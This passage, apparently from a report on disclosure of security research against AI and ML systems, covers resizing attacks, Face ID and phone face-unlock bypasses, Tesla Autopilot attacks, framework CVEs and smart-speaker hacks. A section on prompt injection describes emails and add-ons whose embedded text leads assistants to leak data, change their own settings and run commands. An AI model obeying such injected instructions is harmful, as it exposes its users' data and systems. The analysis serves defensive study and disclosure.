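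Quiring, Klein and colleagues at TU Braunschweig in Germany studied defenses of this kind a year after the attack appeared. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), they report that their own defense prevents every variant of the attack and held up in tests against attackers who had adapted to it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also concludes that the attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some of the preprocessing methods in popular machine-learning platforms are vulnerable by default, whereas Xiao and colleagues had found nearly all the default algorithms vulnerable in the three frameworks they examined, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. But developers on any of these platforms can choose a safer algorithm.

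The resizing attack is therefore much easier to fix than the adversarial examples in the previous section. Switching to a new resizing algorithm stops the attack, whether or not the vendor retrains the model. The vendor would need to test the model after the switch, because a model trained on pictures resized one way might lose some accuracy on pictures resized another way.

### Taped glasses and Apple's Face ID

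Face ID unlocks an iPhone by mapping the shape of the owner's face with a depth-sensing camera. It also checks that the owner's eyes are open and directed at the phone, which is meant to stop someone from unlocking the phone by holding it up to its sleeping owner. This is a form of liveness detection, which checks that a face or voice comes from a live person who is present.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2019, three researchers from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab showed how to get past the check with a pair of glasses and some tape. *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019) explains that the attack exploits an allowance for people who wear glasses, because lenses, especially dark ones, make the eyes harder to see. They found that once Face ID recognizes glasses, it stops collecting depth information from around the eyes and relies on a flat image.

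They then viewed an eye in dim light through an infrared camera. It appeared as a black area with a white spot, the reflection of the phone's infrared lamp. The spot moves with the person's gaze and is centered when they look straight ahead. The researchers stuck black tape on the lenses of ordinary glasses and put a small piece of white tape in the middle of each black patch. Face ID registered the tape as open eyes looking at the phone.

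The glasses took less than two minutes to make and did not have to be adapted to the victim. The researchers' paper lists only the glasses, black tape and white tape, but Symantec's *BlackHat 2019* (2019) described manipulated photographs of eyes taped to the glasses. In the demonstration, the researchers unlocked a victim's phone and transferred money with a payment app.

The tape replaces only the eyes, and Face ID still has to recognize the rest of the face, so the owner must be present and must not react. The Next Web (2019) considered the attack hard to carry out because the attacker has to put glasses on someone without waking them. The researchers' method is a little easier, since the attacker can hold the glasses in front of the face without touching it, but it still fails if the owner wakes up. The attack is mainly a threat to people who are drunk or unconscious, or whose bedroom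 the attacker can already enter.

Chen and colleagues claim a high success rate in their slides but don't give figures or say how many people or phones they tested. They also don't explain how they established that Face ID, whose software is closed, ignores depth around the eyes. These details matter because, as Biometric Update reported, an earlier Black Hat session on Face ID was withdrawn after doubts about whether the attack could be reproduced. The public demonstration is evidence that the taped glasses worked at least once, and others can test the method cheaply.

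The talk also covered attacks that don't require a sleeping victim. Many apps ask users to blink, nod or open their mouths in front of the phone's camera, and look for signs that the camera is filming a photograph or a screen. The researchers built a device that fed video from a computer into an Android circuit board as if it came from the board's own camera. Because no camera was filming a screen, the video had none of the usual signs of one. An attacker with a photograph of the victim and identifying data stolen from the victim's phone could then try to log in to an account or recover its password. The researchers don't name the apps they tested.

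For Face ID, they proposed a two-step check. The phone would first examine the texture of the eye area to rule out a flat imitation, then measure the area's depth, even when the user wears glasses. Neither their paper nor their slides mention a report to Apple or a reply from it. They may have contacted Apple privately, but they don't say whether Apple accepted the finding or changed Face ID in response.

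### RealAI's test of 20 phones

RealAI's glasses were meant to make one person's face pass for another's, whereas the taped glasses helped an attacker use the owner's own face. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reported that the company's researchers took a photograph of the target, computed a pattern for the area around the eyes, printed it, cut it out and stuck it to a glasses frame. A tester then put on the glasses and looked at the phone.

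The researchers tried this on 20 phones. Nineteen were Android phones from the top five Chinese brands, ranging from cheap models to a flagship released in December 2020, and they unlocked all 19 within 15 minutes. They could not unlock the only Western phone, an iPhone 11. The test apparently included no Korean phone, since *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes*, a summary by 21CTO, gives the totals as 19 domestic phones and one foreign one. The summary is a condensed repost, so it is weak evidence, but its totals match Kang's.

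Face recognition normally turns a face into an embedding and compares it with the one stored for the owner. The phone unlocks if the two are similar enough. In the terms of the previous section, an attacker with face *a* who wants to pass for a victim with face *b* looks for a printed pattern *p* that would

maximize cos[*f*(*a* + *p*), *f*(*b*)],

where *f* is the face recognition network and *a* + *p* is the attacker's face with the pattern on it. Kang doesn't describe RealAI's algorithm, but Java Architect Essentials, in *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, another condensed repost, also describes a search for the greatest similarity. According to this repost, the researchers enrolled the same face on every phone. If one pattern opened all 19, RealAI had probably made a transfer attack that worked across the networks of several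 makers.

However, the test did not include an unaltered photo on the same 19 phones, so it cannot show how much RealAI's computed pattern contributed. The pattern came from a photograph of the victim's eyes, and some phones may have opened for the plain photograph. Many Android phones still have that weakness. OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026) reports that the British consumer group Which? used a printed photo to unlock 64% of the Android phones it had tested since 2022. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, names Motorola, OnePlus and Samsung among the brands affected, and lists iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few "Pro" Android models as exceptions.

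Later research also suggests that the 19 phones had weak liveness checks or none. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *ProjAttacker* that such checks often stop physical attacks on face recognition. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) likewise finds that attacks designed only for the recognition network are much less practical against products that also use a model to detect fakes, though its own attack aims to fool both models at once.

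The iPhone probably resisted the attack because Face ID measures depth. A printed pattern can make the area around the attacker's eyes look like the victim's, but it cannot change the shape of the attacker's nose, cheeks and jaw. The Xuanwu researchers did not have this problem because the owner's real face was behind their taped glasses.

RealAI also used the method to pass the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the victim's name. These attacks are more serious than unlocking a phone because someone could use them for fraud without touching the victim's device. RealAI said the algorithm was difficult to develop, but warned that attacks would become much easier if someone released it. It recommended that makers add a module to detect adversarial examples.

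Kang doesn't name the Android makers or mention any warning to them. Leaving out the names may have protected phone owners for a while, but it also kept them from finding out whether their phones were affected. Outsiders can't easily check the claim either, because they don't know which 19 models to test.

### Effort, fixes and disclosure

| | Image resizing | Face ID with taped glasses | RealAI's printed glasses |
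|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A computer and up to 150 queries per service | Glasses, tape, the phone and its unresponsive owner | A photo of the owner, a specialized algorithm, a printer and the phone |
| Fix without retraining the main model | Yes, a different scaling algorithm | Probably, a stricter rule or extra check for glasses | Partly, an added liveness check or limits on use |
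| Vendors' replies on record | All four | None | None |

The attack with taped glasses is the cheapest of these to prepare but the hardest to use at scale, because each theft requires a sleeping victim. The resizing attack takes more skill to develop, but one person can then produce any number of pictures from anywhere. RealAI's attack falls between them. A criminal group with the algorithm could make glasses from photographs found online, but would still need each victim's phone unless the app accepts a face on a new device.

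The possible fixes would also affect users differently. Users would not notice a change of scaling algorithm. If Apple required depth data from eyes behind glasses, some people in sunglasses might have to enter a passcode more often, because dark lenses can make the measurement unreliable. For the texture check that the Xuanwu researchers proposed, Apple would have to train a new classifier but could keep its face-matching network. An Android maker whose phone has only an ordinary front camera has fewer options. It could add a model to detect printed patterns, which attackers would then try to fool too, or stop allowing face recognition for payments and other sensitive uses.

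Of the three studies, only the resizing study documents vendors receiving a report and answering it. It is also the only one that went through academic peer review, but peer review is unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference, since Baidu X-Lab's papers on cloud classifiers contain no such record. The resizing researchers could give the four companies a well-understood cause and several practical remedies, so the companies had something to confirm and work on. The Xuanwu researchers could have given Apple much the same, because they had identified a specific weakness in how Face ID treats glasses and proposed a way to close it. Even if they never sent a report, they published enough for Apple to reproduce the attack after the talk. Kang's account of RealAI's test would help a phone maker much less, because it omits the pattern and the names of the phones.

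## Flaws in the software around a model

The third finding in Keen Security Lab's 2019 report on Tesla was that the lab could take over the Autopilot computer and steer the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla dismissed the report's wiper and lane attacks as unrealistic, but responded to this finding by pointing to two security updates. When a flaw is in code, vendors and researchers usually agree that it is a flaw and argue about dates, severity and credit.

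### Steering by gamepad

The Autopilot computer sends steering commands when the car parks itself or uses adaptive cruise control, and a second chip passes them to the power steering. Each command carries a counter and a checksum, and the car has a backup connection for comparison, so it should reject forged or repeated commands. These protections failed because Keen Security Lab controlled the computer that produced the genuine commands and could change the steering angle in them.

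The gamepad connected to a mobile device by Bluetooth. The car fetched commands from that device over a mobile network or Wi-Fi, and returned its actual steering angle so that the device could calculate the next command. The amount of control depended on what the car was doing.

| State of the car | Keen's control of the steering |
|---|---|
| Parked | Unlimited |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | Possible at about 8 km/h |
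| Adaptive cruise control on, at high speed | Unlimited |
| Adaptive cruise control off | Possible "by one chance" |

In the second case, the computer seemed to register the car as parking itself. Keen doesn't explain "by one chance", which could mean a single command or a single successful attempt. It also doesn't give the speed in the third case or say whether a driver could overpower the steering. Tesla's reply to the lane attack relied on the driver's ability to take over, but its reply about the gamepad didn't mention that ability.

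### Two accounts of the fix

Keen Security Lab says it used a flaw in release 2018.6.1 to gain full control of the Autopilot computer, and that Tesla fixed the flaw in release 2018.24. Keen had reached the same computer in 2017 through an earlier chain of attacks, and says Tesla fixed the flaws involved after the lab reported them. In a reply that Keen published, Tesla said it had fixed the "primary vulnerability" with an update in 2017 and another in 2018, "both of which we released before this group reported this research to us".

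Both accounts can be true if "this research" means the 2019 study. Tesla numbers its releases by year and week, so 2018.24 dates from about June 2018, nine months before Keen published. Keen doesn't say when it sent Tesla the study, but if it did so after that release, both updates came first.

The technical history is also consistent with both accounts. In 2017 and 2018, Keen took over the Autopilot computer through the program that installs its updates. Tesla may have closed one route in 2017 and a related one the following year. But the 2017 update cannot have fixed the flaw behind the gamepad demonstration, because that flaw was still exploitable in an early 2018 release. Tesla's statement is true of the two updates together but not of the first alone.

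Tesla's wording also obscures Keen's part in the 2017 update, which Tesla released after its security team confirmed a report from the lab. It is less clear what prompted the 2018 fix. Keen may have reported the second flaw separately, or Tesla may have found it while strengthening the update program. MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla had told Forbes it fixed the steering flaw in its "most recent software update". This may be a loose paraphrase, since a June 2018 release was unlikely to be the most recent by spring 2019.

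Keen claimed to have steered the car remotely, but its study doesn't show that a stranger could have done this to a fully updated Tesla in early 2018. The lab documents a way into the Autopilot computer on release 2018.6.1 from the car's internal network. For getting in from outside, it refers to the earlier exploit chain, which Tesla had fixed.

Repeated reports made Tesla's cars harder to attack. In 2016, Keen used a well-known flaw in the kernel, the core of the car's operating system. Tesla then moved to a much newer kernel, so Nie and colleagues at Keen had to find an unknown flaw for their 2017 attack, CVE-2017-6261, which they say took a lot of work. They needed another, CVE-2017-9983, to get past the code signing that Tesla had added after their first report. Tesla was slower to replace the outdated software underlying the car's web browser. It quickly fixed the two flaws that Keen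 had used in 2016 but kept that software until early 2018, so the lab got in through a third flaw.

In March 2019, the month Keen published its wiper and lane attacks, it also reported two flaws in the car's wireless connection that could let an attacker in remotely. CnTechPost (2020) writes that Tesla fixed them in release 2019.36.2, which, judging by its number, dates from about September, some six months after the report. Marvell, which also had to fix the flaw on its side, issued a security bulletin. Tesla's bug bounty on Bugcrowd also treats software flaws differently from the stickers, paying for full control of the Autopilot computer but not for lines added to a road.

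### Qihoo 360 and the deep learning frameworks

Most developers create neural networks with a framework, a collection of ready-made code for building, training and running models. The framework relies on other packages to read images, process sound and do arithmetic. A flaw in the framework or any of these packages can affect every product that uses it.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), from Qihoo 360's Security Research Lab and two American universities, looked for such flaws in Google's TensorFlow and two other frameworks. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, their paper, lists 15 flaws with CVE numbers.

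| Framework | Lines of code | Packages it depends on | CVEs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | over 887,000 | 97 | 2 |
| Caffe | over 127,000 | 137 | 13 |
| Torch | over 590,000 | 48 | 11 |

The last column adds up to more than 15 because 11 of the flaws, including CVE-2017-12597 and CVE-2017-14136, affected both Caffe and Torch. All 11 were in OpenCV, a widely used image library. The other four were also in outside packages, so none of the 15 was in a framework's own code. Torch's standard version could read few image formats, so the researchers studied a version combined with OpenCV, which accounted for every flaw listed for Torch.

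Most of the flaws could crash a program or make it hang. For example, a flaw in the numpy package meant that a specially made sound file could send a TensorFlow program for classifying city noises into an endless loop. A more serious flaw, in OpenCV, let the researchers use a malformed image to gain remote control of a machine running one of Caffe's sample programs.

Some flaws could also let an attacker overwrite a model's answer in memory or make the program skip part of the model. The program could then label a picture of a dog "cat" even though the network had learned to recognize dogs. To the user, this would look like the result of an adversarial example, but the developer could fix it without retraining the model, for instance with a patch that rejects images with impossible dimensions. Xiao and colleagues describe such an attack as possible but do not report carrying one out.

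They also note that a product with a built-in camera is harder to attack with malformed files, because an outsider cannot give it a file directly. The camera does not protect against stickers placed in its view, and a cloud service that accepts uploads is exposed to both malformed files and altered pictures.

The researchers found the flaws mostly by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Many fuzzing tools look for inputs that make the program run new parts of its code. This works poorly inside a neural network, because almost every image passes through the same layers and only the numbers differ. *AIModel-Mutator* (2021), a later Black Hat talk on TensorFlow, described a related problem in which fuzzing a framework's individual functions missed flaws deeper in its logic.

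The developers confirmed the flaws and fixed many of them as Xiao and colleagues had suggested. The study doesn't date the individual reports, so how long the fixes took is unknown. Stevens and five co-authors had worked on the subject before Qihoo 360. Their paper *Summoning Demons* reported five flaws in machine-learning software in January 2017, and they obtained three new CVE numbers.

### Tencent's reports on TensorFlow

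Tencent's Blade Team announced flaws in TensorFlow itself in December 2017. In a statement quoted in Caixin Global's *Tencent Finds Vulnerabilities in Google’s AI System* (2017), Tencent called them a "significant security loophole" that ordinary hackers could exploit with few resources. Yang Yong, the team's head, told TechNode (2017) that an attacker could take full control of a system, steal the model and invade users' privacy. The team had reported the problem to Google, according to TechNode.

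Google's list of TensorFlow security advisories credits the Blade Team for several entries from 2018, including TFSA-2018-004 to TFSA-2018-006. Those three concern a model's saved-state file, an outdated compression package and a configuration file. A specially made saved-state or configuration file could make TensorFlow access memory it should not.

These are probably among the flaws that Tencent had announced, though neither the advisories nor the news reports link them. All three flaws affected versions up to 1.7, which Google released in March 2018. If they are the same flaws, Tencent told Google privately first but publicized them at least three months before users could install a fix. The announcement described the danger in general terms, which limited the harm but made the claim hard to check.

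The public CVE records came even later. Tenable's *CVE-2018-7575* (2019) links that CVE number to advisory TFSA-2018-004 and gives a publication date of April 24, 2019, 16 months after Tencent's announcement. The record for another flaw, CVE-2018-8825, was published on April 23, although OSV's *PYSEC-2019-208* (2019) shows that version 1.7.1 had already fixed it. A company that relied on CVE records to decide what to update would have learned of both flaws long after the fix was available.

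Their severity is also debatable. Tenable's record gives CVE-2018-7575 a score of 9.8 out of 10, the score for a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network without help from the victim. But according to the title of TensorFlow's advisory, the flaw involves a program reading outside its allotted memory when it opens a saved model file. To exploit that, an attacker would normally have to get someone to open the file. Developers often download models made by others, so this does happen, but the attack is less direct than the score implies. The high score therefore doesn't prove that "ordinary hackers" could have taken over TensorFlow systems at will.

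After the Blade Team, TensorFlow's advisories credit Baidu's security lab in 2019 and Qihoo 360's AIVul Team in 2020. TensorFlow published 200 advisories in 2021 and 170 in 2022, far more than in earlier years. Of those from 2022, 20 credit the AIVul Team and three credit Baidu, while about 40 credit researchers at Brown University in the United States. TensorFlow published 20 advisories in 2023, and 15 of them credit the AIVul Team.

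The number of advisories is a poor measure of danger, since many of these flaws only crash a program. But the advisories do show that a Chinese security company and an American vendor worked together for years. The company reported flaws, and the vendor fixed them and credited the people who found them. Several entries name individual employees, such as Yu Tian and Wang Xuan, as well as the company. The United States had already placed Qihoo 360 on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, but the advisories continued.

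### Smart speakers from Amazon and Google

The Blade Team next attacked a finished product, Amazon's Echo speaker. The attack could make an Echo secretly record its surroundings and send the recording to the attacker. The team presented it at DEF CON on August 12, 2018, in a talk titled *Breaking Smart Speakers*.

According to the South China Morning Post, the attack exploited the software through which Amazon's speakers communicate with each other. It did not trick their speech recognition. The attacker had to alter the firmware on his own Echo and then connect it to the victim's network. This rules out mass attacks over the internet, but a hotel guest or a visitor with the Wi-Fi password might have carried it out.

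Tencent gave Amazon the details in May 2018, and Amazon had fixed all the flaws by July, according to Asia Times' *Tencent’s security team easily hacks Amazon Echo*. The fixes therefore came before the talk. No CVE number appears to have been published for the Echo flaws, so later researchers have only the talk and press reports to rely on.

The team also attacked Google Home and found flaws in two programs that many phones, browsers and other connected devices contain. *Exploring The New World*, the team's account of the work, describes three flaws in SQLite, a small database program built into Google's Chrome browser (CVE-2018-20346, CVE-2018-20505 and CVE-2018-20506), and two in Curl, a program for transferring data (CVE-2018-16890 and CVE-2019-3822).

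The team published a warning about SQLite after the two vendors it had dealt with, Google and the SQLite developers, had released their fixes. Every other company that used SQLite still had to install the new version in its own products, and waiting for all of them would have meant waiting indefinitely. This problem is familiar from ordinary software, and a researcher who finds that one adversarial picture fools many companies' models faces a similar one, although the companies using SQLite at least had a corrected version to install.

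### Prompt injection

Some of this research has since moved on to software that runs language models, including the servers that load a model and answer requests, and agents, which let a model read files, send messages or run commands. The servers can have the same kinds of flaws as TensorFlow because they also open files and process requests from strangers. Agents add a different risk, which Tencent's Zhuque Lab took up in January 2026 with its analysis of malicious add-ons for coding assistants. Such an add-on may contain harmful code, or it may contain only text that the assistant obeys.

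In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text that it should only read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of text. It is trained to give them different weight, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

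Older software had a similar problem. Attackers could type database commands into a web form, and a badly written website would run them. Developers solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the data could never run as a command. Nobody has found an equally strict separation for language models. A developer can train a model to ignore suspicious instructions, but an attacker can reword them, just as an attacker can search for a new noise pattern after a vendor retrains an image classifier.

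Microsoft has treated some cases of prompt injection as vulnerabilities, although by the definitions used so far prompt injection is a model flaw. In June 2025 it published CVE-2025-32711, for a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an email that later caused the assistant to leak a company's internal information, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In August 2025 it patched CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Injected text could lead that assistant to change its own settings and then run commands without asking the user. Neither discovery came from a Chinese lab, but a Chinese lab could cite both as precedents when reporting a similar flaw.

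Microsoft could patch these products because an attack did harm only if the model followed the attacker's instruction and the surrounding software carried out the resulting action. A vendor may be unable to reliably stop the model from following such instructions, but it can block the action. For instance, it can stop an assistant from sending data to unknown addresses or require the user's approval before the assistant changes its settings. These rules work however the attacker words the instruction, and the vendor can test them like any other code.

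The rule can also make an agent less useful, because one that asks for approval before every action saves its user little time. People who see many such requests may start approving them without reading. If the vendor blocks only the action in the researcher's report, the CVE number covers only that flaw, and the model remains as easy to mislead as before. Another researcher may then find a different action that does similar damage.

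The oncoming-lane check that Keen proposed for Autopilot also works on the second step, since it would stop the car from following a false lane even if the network still detected one. It is harder to build than a rule about email because it depends on interpreting the road from sensor data, while an assistant's software has the exact address it is about to send data to.

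## Whether a fooled model counts as a vulnerability

Tesla fixed the software flaw that had let Keen take over the Autopilot computer, and called it a vulnerability. It did not use that word for the stickers or the television picture. The label matters because vendors seldom offer bounties, CVE numbers or deadlines for anything but vulnerabilities.

### Tesla's case against the stickers

Tesla wrote a separate reply to each finding in the 2019 study, and Keen Security Lab published all three with its summary. The reply on lane recognition has three premises:

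1. The researchers changed the car's surroundings, for example by "placing tape on the road or altering lane lines".
2. A driver can easily override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes.
3. A driver should be prepared to do so at all times.

Tesla concluded that the attack was "not a real-world concern".

The first premise is true, but every attack involves someone doing something unusual. The premise counts against Keen's finding only if anyone willing to tamper with a road could cause a crash anyway. Tesla makes that claim as a joke in its bug bounty rules. Its *NEW REWARDS section on the brief*, an undated notice on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, excludes "adding lines to the road" and labels such tricks "CWE-XKCD-1958 attacks". CWE is a real catalog of software weaknesses, and 1958 is the number of a strip in the web comic xkcd. In the strip, transcribed in explain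 xkcd's *1958*, a character worries that people could make self-driving cars crash by painting fake lines or dropping a cutout of a pedestrian onto a highway. He then realizes that these tricks would also work on human drivers, and that most people aren't murderers.

This argument is good for a cutout pedestrian or a fully repainted lane but weaker for Keen's stickers, because a human driver would not follow a few small marks across an intersection into oncoming traffic. The stickers affect only cars whose detector accepts them, and other drivers notice nothing wrong. The Register's *FYI* (2019) adds that crash investigators would have had great difficulty spotting them, so an attacker who used them would run less risk of being caught than someone who drops a rock on a highway.

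The second premise is also true, since nothing in Keen's account suggests that the stickers stopped the driver from turning the wheel. But Tesla's conclusion depends on drivers turning it in time, which the reaction times discussed earlier make doubtful. The third premise doesn't support that conclusion either, because it describes drivers' duty, not their likely behavior. The duty may settle who is to blame for a crash without making the crash less likely.

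Tesla could have argued more convincingly that an attacker who takes over a car's software remotely might do the same to thousands of cars, while stickers affect one intersection until someone removes them. This would justify giving software flaws priority and paying more for them, but not dismissing the stickers entirely.

In its reply about the gamepad, Tesla added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. That is some evidence that few people want to attack cars this way. But a driver whose Autopilot was fooled by a thin strip on the road might never find out, and would probably report that Autopilot had made a mistake.

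### The wipers

Tesla's reply about the wipers was stronger. The company pointed out that Keen had put a television directly in front of the windshield, which "is not a real-world situation that drivers would face". It added that the owner's manual described the automatic setting as a beta feature and that customers could control the wipers by hand.

The beta label barely supports Tesla's case, because it warns buyers about mistakes but doesn't address whether an outsider can cause them on purpose. The other two points are sound, because the test was limited and the harm was minor.

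Tesla also said that the wiper attack was not "a safety or security issue". It did not say this about the false-lane attack, which it dismissed only as unrealistic. The difference may be accidental, but Tesla would have had a much harder time denying that a car driving toward oncoming traffic was a safety issue.

### Keen's answer

Keen Security Lab argued that the car should have recognized the oncoming lane, an ability it called "one of the necessary functions for autonomous driving" on ordinary roads. That argument holds whether an attacker placed the stickers or a road crew left stray marks. The lab did not dispute that it had altered the road or that a driver could take over.

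Tesla could reply that Autopilot was not autonomous driving. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns* describes it as a Level 2 system, which assists a driver who remains responsible for the car. But SlashGear also notes that Tesla was selling a "full self-driving" option that did not yet work, and insisting that its existing sensors would be enough for a car to drive itself. Keen held Autopilot to that promise, while Tesla defended the system it had already delivered.

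Keen reserved "vulnerabilities" for the code errors that had let it into the computer. It called the wiper and lane findings "flaws" and, in its conclusion, "potential product defects". So the lab never formally claimed that these findings were vulnerabilities, although Tesla is often described as having denied that they were.

Enrique Dans, an outside academic at IE Business School, mostly sided with Tesla. He told FreightWaves that the stickers were "not a bug" but more like a booby trap, though he thought the findings might merit some changes to the car. He also said it would be extremely difficult to set a limit on which kinds of tampering a car should withstand. Keen's proposal does set a limit, however, because a carmaker doesn't have to anticipate every object that someone might put on a road if it can stop the car from entering an oncoming lane, whatever the cause.

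### Praise without payment

Tesla did not pay Keen for the 2019 report. In a press statement reproduced in Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic*, the company said the report was not eligible for an award but had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill". It looked forward to more reports from the group. Tesla also said it had started its bounty program in 2014 to solicit "this exact type of feedback", which seems inconsistent with the refusal to pay.

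Tesla didn't give a reason for the refusal, but the rest of its statement suggests two. It had already patched the software flaw, and it attributed the other findings to an artificially altered environment.

On April 1, 2019, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter, "Solid work by Keen, as usual." The Register's subheading credited him with fixing the bugs, but its article said it was unclear whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws. The top award in Tesla's program was then $15,000, according to FreightWaves, and a public compliment from Musk was probably worth more to a lab owned by Tencent.

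In its shorter answer to the 2021 follow-up, Tesla still treated the driver as the remedy. Jing and colleagues sent the company details of their method and videos of the car being misled. By their account, Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behavior in Autosteer mode and emphasized that the driver should still pay full attention. The researchers called the problem a "vulnerability", which Keen had not done in 2019, but Tesla mentioned no plan to fix it. They neither quote nor date the reply, so it is impossible to tell whether Tesla still considered the attack unrealistic.

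### Three definitions of a vulnerability

The disagreement is partly about the word "vulnerability", which security teams, standards bodies and engineers use in at least three ways. Each definition gives a different answer about whether the wipers, the false lane and a chatbot's wrong description of a photograph count.

#### A breach of a security boundary

Microsoft's criteria for Windows updates rely on security boundaries, which separate parts of a system that have different levels of trust. For example, a web page should not be able to read the files on a user's computer. A flaw that lets it do so breaches a boundary, and Microsoft will normally fix it if it is severe enough.

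Fooling a model usually involves no such breach. A car's camera has to accept light from whatever is in front of it, and Keen's television and stickers gave the lab no access to the car's data or code. By this definition, neither attack exploited a vulnerability.

The CVE Program's rules allow a broader reading. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Presumably every carmaker agrees that a stranger on the sidewalk must not be able to steer its cars. If this is an implicit policy, the false lane violates it, much as an email that makes an office assistant send out private data violates a policy.

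One weakness in the comparison is that road markings are supposed to guide a car, while an email isn't supposed to give the assistant orders. Tesla would have to make its cars follow only authorized markings, and no carmaker has a way to do that because a camera can't check who applied the paint.

Whether an altered photograph that fools a model counts as a vulnerability depends on whether it gets past a security control. If a user uploads an altered photo of a panda and the chatbot describes it to that same user as a woman, the photo crosses no security boundary. If the same technique gets a violent picture past a filter, as it did in the tests on Google's Bard, the attacker has defeated a control that the vendor installed.

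#### An exploitable route to harm

NIST, the American standards agency, defines a vulnerability more broadly in its security glossary, as any weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A weakness therefore counts if someone can use it to cause harm, whether or not the attacker crosses a boundary inside the product.

The false lane clearly counts as a vulnerability unless drivers would reliably prevent the harm. The wipers barely count. Misdescribing a panda harms nobody, but the same error could matter to a blind person who uses a chatbot to identify a medicine.

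This definition is too broad. It would include throwing a brick from a bridge at a windshield, which nobody reports to a carmaker's security team. One way to narrow it is to exclude attacks that would also defeat a competent human. That would rule out the brick and the cutout pedestrian in the comic, but not Keen's stickers. Another is to include only attacks whose harm the vendor can reasonably prevent. Keen and its partners proposed several defenses against the false lane but tested none of them, so Tesla could still have argued that these defenses would cause more errors than they prevented.

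Potential harm also differs from actual harm. The AI Incident Database first listed Keen's study as *Incident 159*, then downgraded it to an "issue" because it did not meet the database's current criteria. A staged test that hurts nobody is not an accident, but it can show how one could happen, which is the reason for testing.

#### A departure from the stated function

Keen's phrase "potential product defects" suggests a third definition, under which a product is vulnerable if an attacker can make it fail to do what its maker says it does. All three examples appear to meet this definition. Automatic wipers should start when the glass is wet, Autosteer should keep the car in its lane, and a chatbot that accepts photographs should describe what they show.

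The vendor writes the description of what its product is supposed to do. Tesla's manual called the wiper setting a beta feature, and the company's reply to Keen's lane research said that a driver has to supervise the system. If Autosteer's function is to keep a car in its lane as long as an alert driver corrects any mistakes, the car Keen tested did nothing contrary to that description.

A vendor's advertising may promise more than its manual does. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* describes one such case. In November 2023, the DMV accused Tesla of falsely advertising cars that could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla later changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name makes a buyer less likely to trust the car too much, but it doesn't change how the car responds to a sticker. Under the stated-function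 test, a vendor could therefore stop some flaws from counting as vulnerabilities by changing only its advertising.

The test also covers every ordinary mistake. A chatbot with millions of users misdescribes many pictures each day without any attacker, and a security team can't treat each one as an emergency. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a trial at DEF CON in August 2024 that used a different remedy. In the trial, 495 hackers examined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organizers paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed a public correction about its purpose, abilities or hazards. Participants didn't have to prove a breach, and the institute didn't have to promise to improve the model. This remedy suits an overstated claim about a chatbot, but correcting the documentation would not have prevented Keen's car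 from entering the oncoming lane.

| Definition | Wipers start on dry glass | Car follows a false lane | Chatbot misdescribes a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security boundary | No | No, unless outside control of the steering counts | Only if it defeats a filter or another control |
| Exploitable route to harm | Barely | Yes, if drivers can't reliably prevent it | Depends on how people use the description |
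| Departure from the stated function | Yes, though labeled beta | Yes by the name Autosteer, less clearly by the manual | Yes, as with any ordinary error |

For a car, the risk of harm is the most useful of these tests. Knowing whether an attack crossed a security boundary helps a vendor decide which team should handle a report and whether a patch is possible, but it does little to show how dangerous the attack is. Judged by the risk of harm, Tesla was right about the wipers but wrong to dismiss the false lane. Its objection that Keen had staged the scene would have been reasonable as an argument about how likely an attack was, especially since Keen gave no success rates.

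### Whether nationality shaped the reply

Tesla's replies to other teams give little reason to suspect that it was quicker to dismiss the finding because it came from a Chinese company.

The closest comparison is with researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla Model X brake for a pedestrian projected onto the road. They also made a Tesla stop for a road sign that flashed briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard. According to their web page, 125 milliseconds was enough. A WIRED report reposted by the university, Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, gives 0.42 seconds as the time that reliably fooled the Tesla.

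The team wrote to Tesla and to Mobileye, the Israeli maker of driver-assistance cameras, through their bug bounty programs from May to October 2019, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*. Tesla declined to comment because some of the work had used an experimental system for recognizing stop signs. In October 2020, Tesla sent the researchers nearly the same argument it had given Keen, that Autopilot is meant "only with a fully attentive driver" whose hands are on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people don't use it that way, so the threat needs a remedy "regardless of [Tesla's] warnings".

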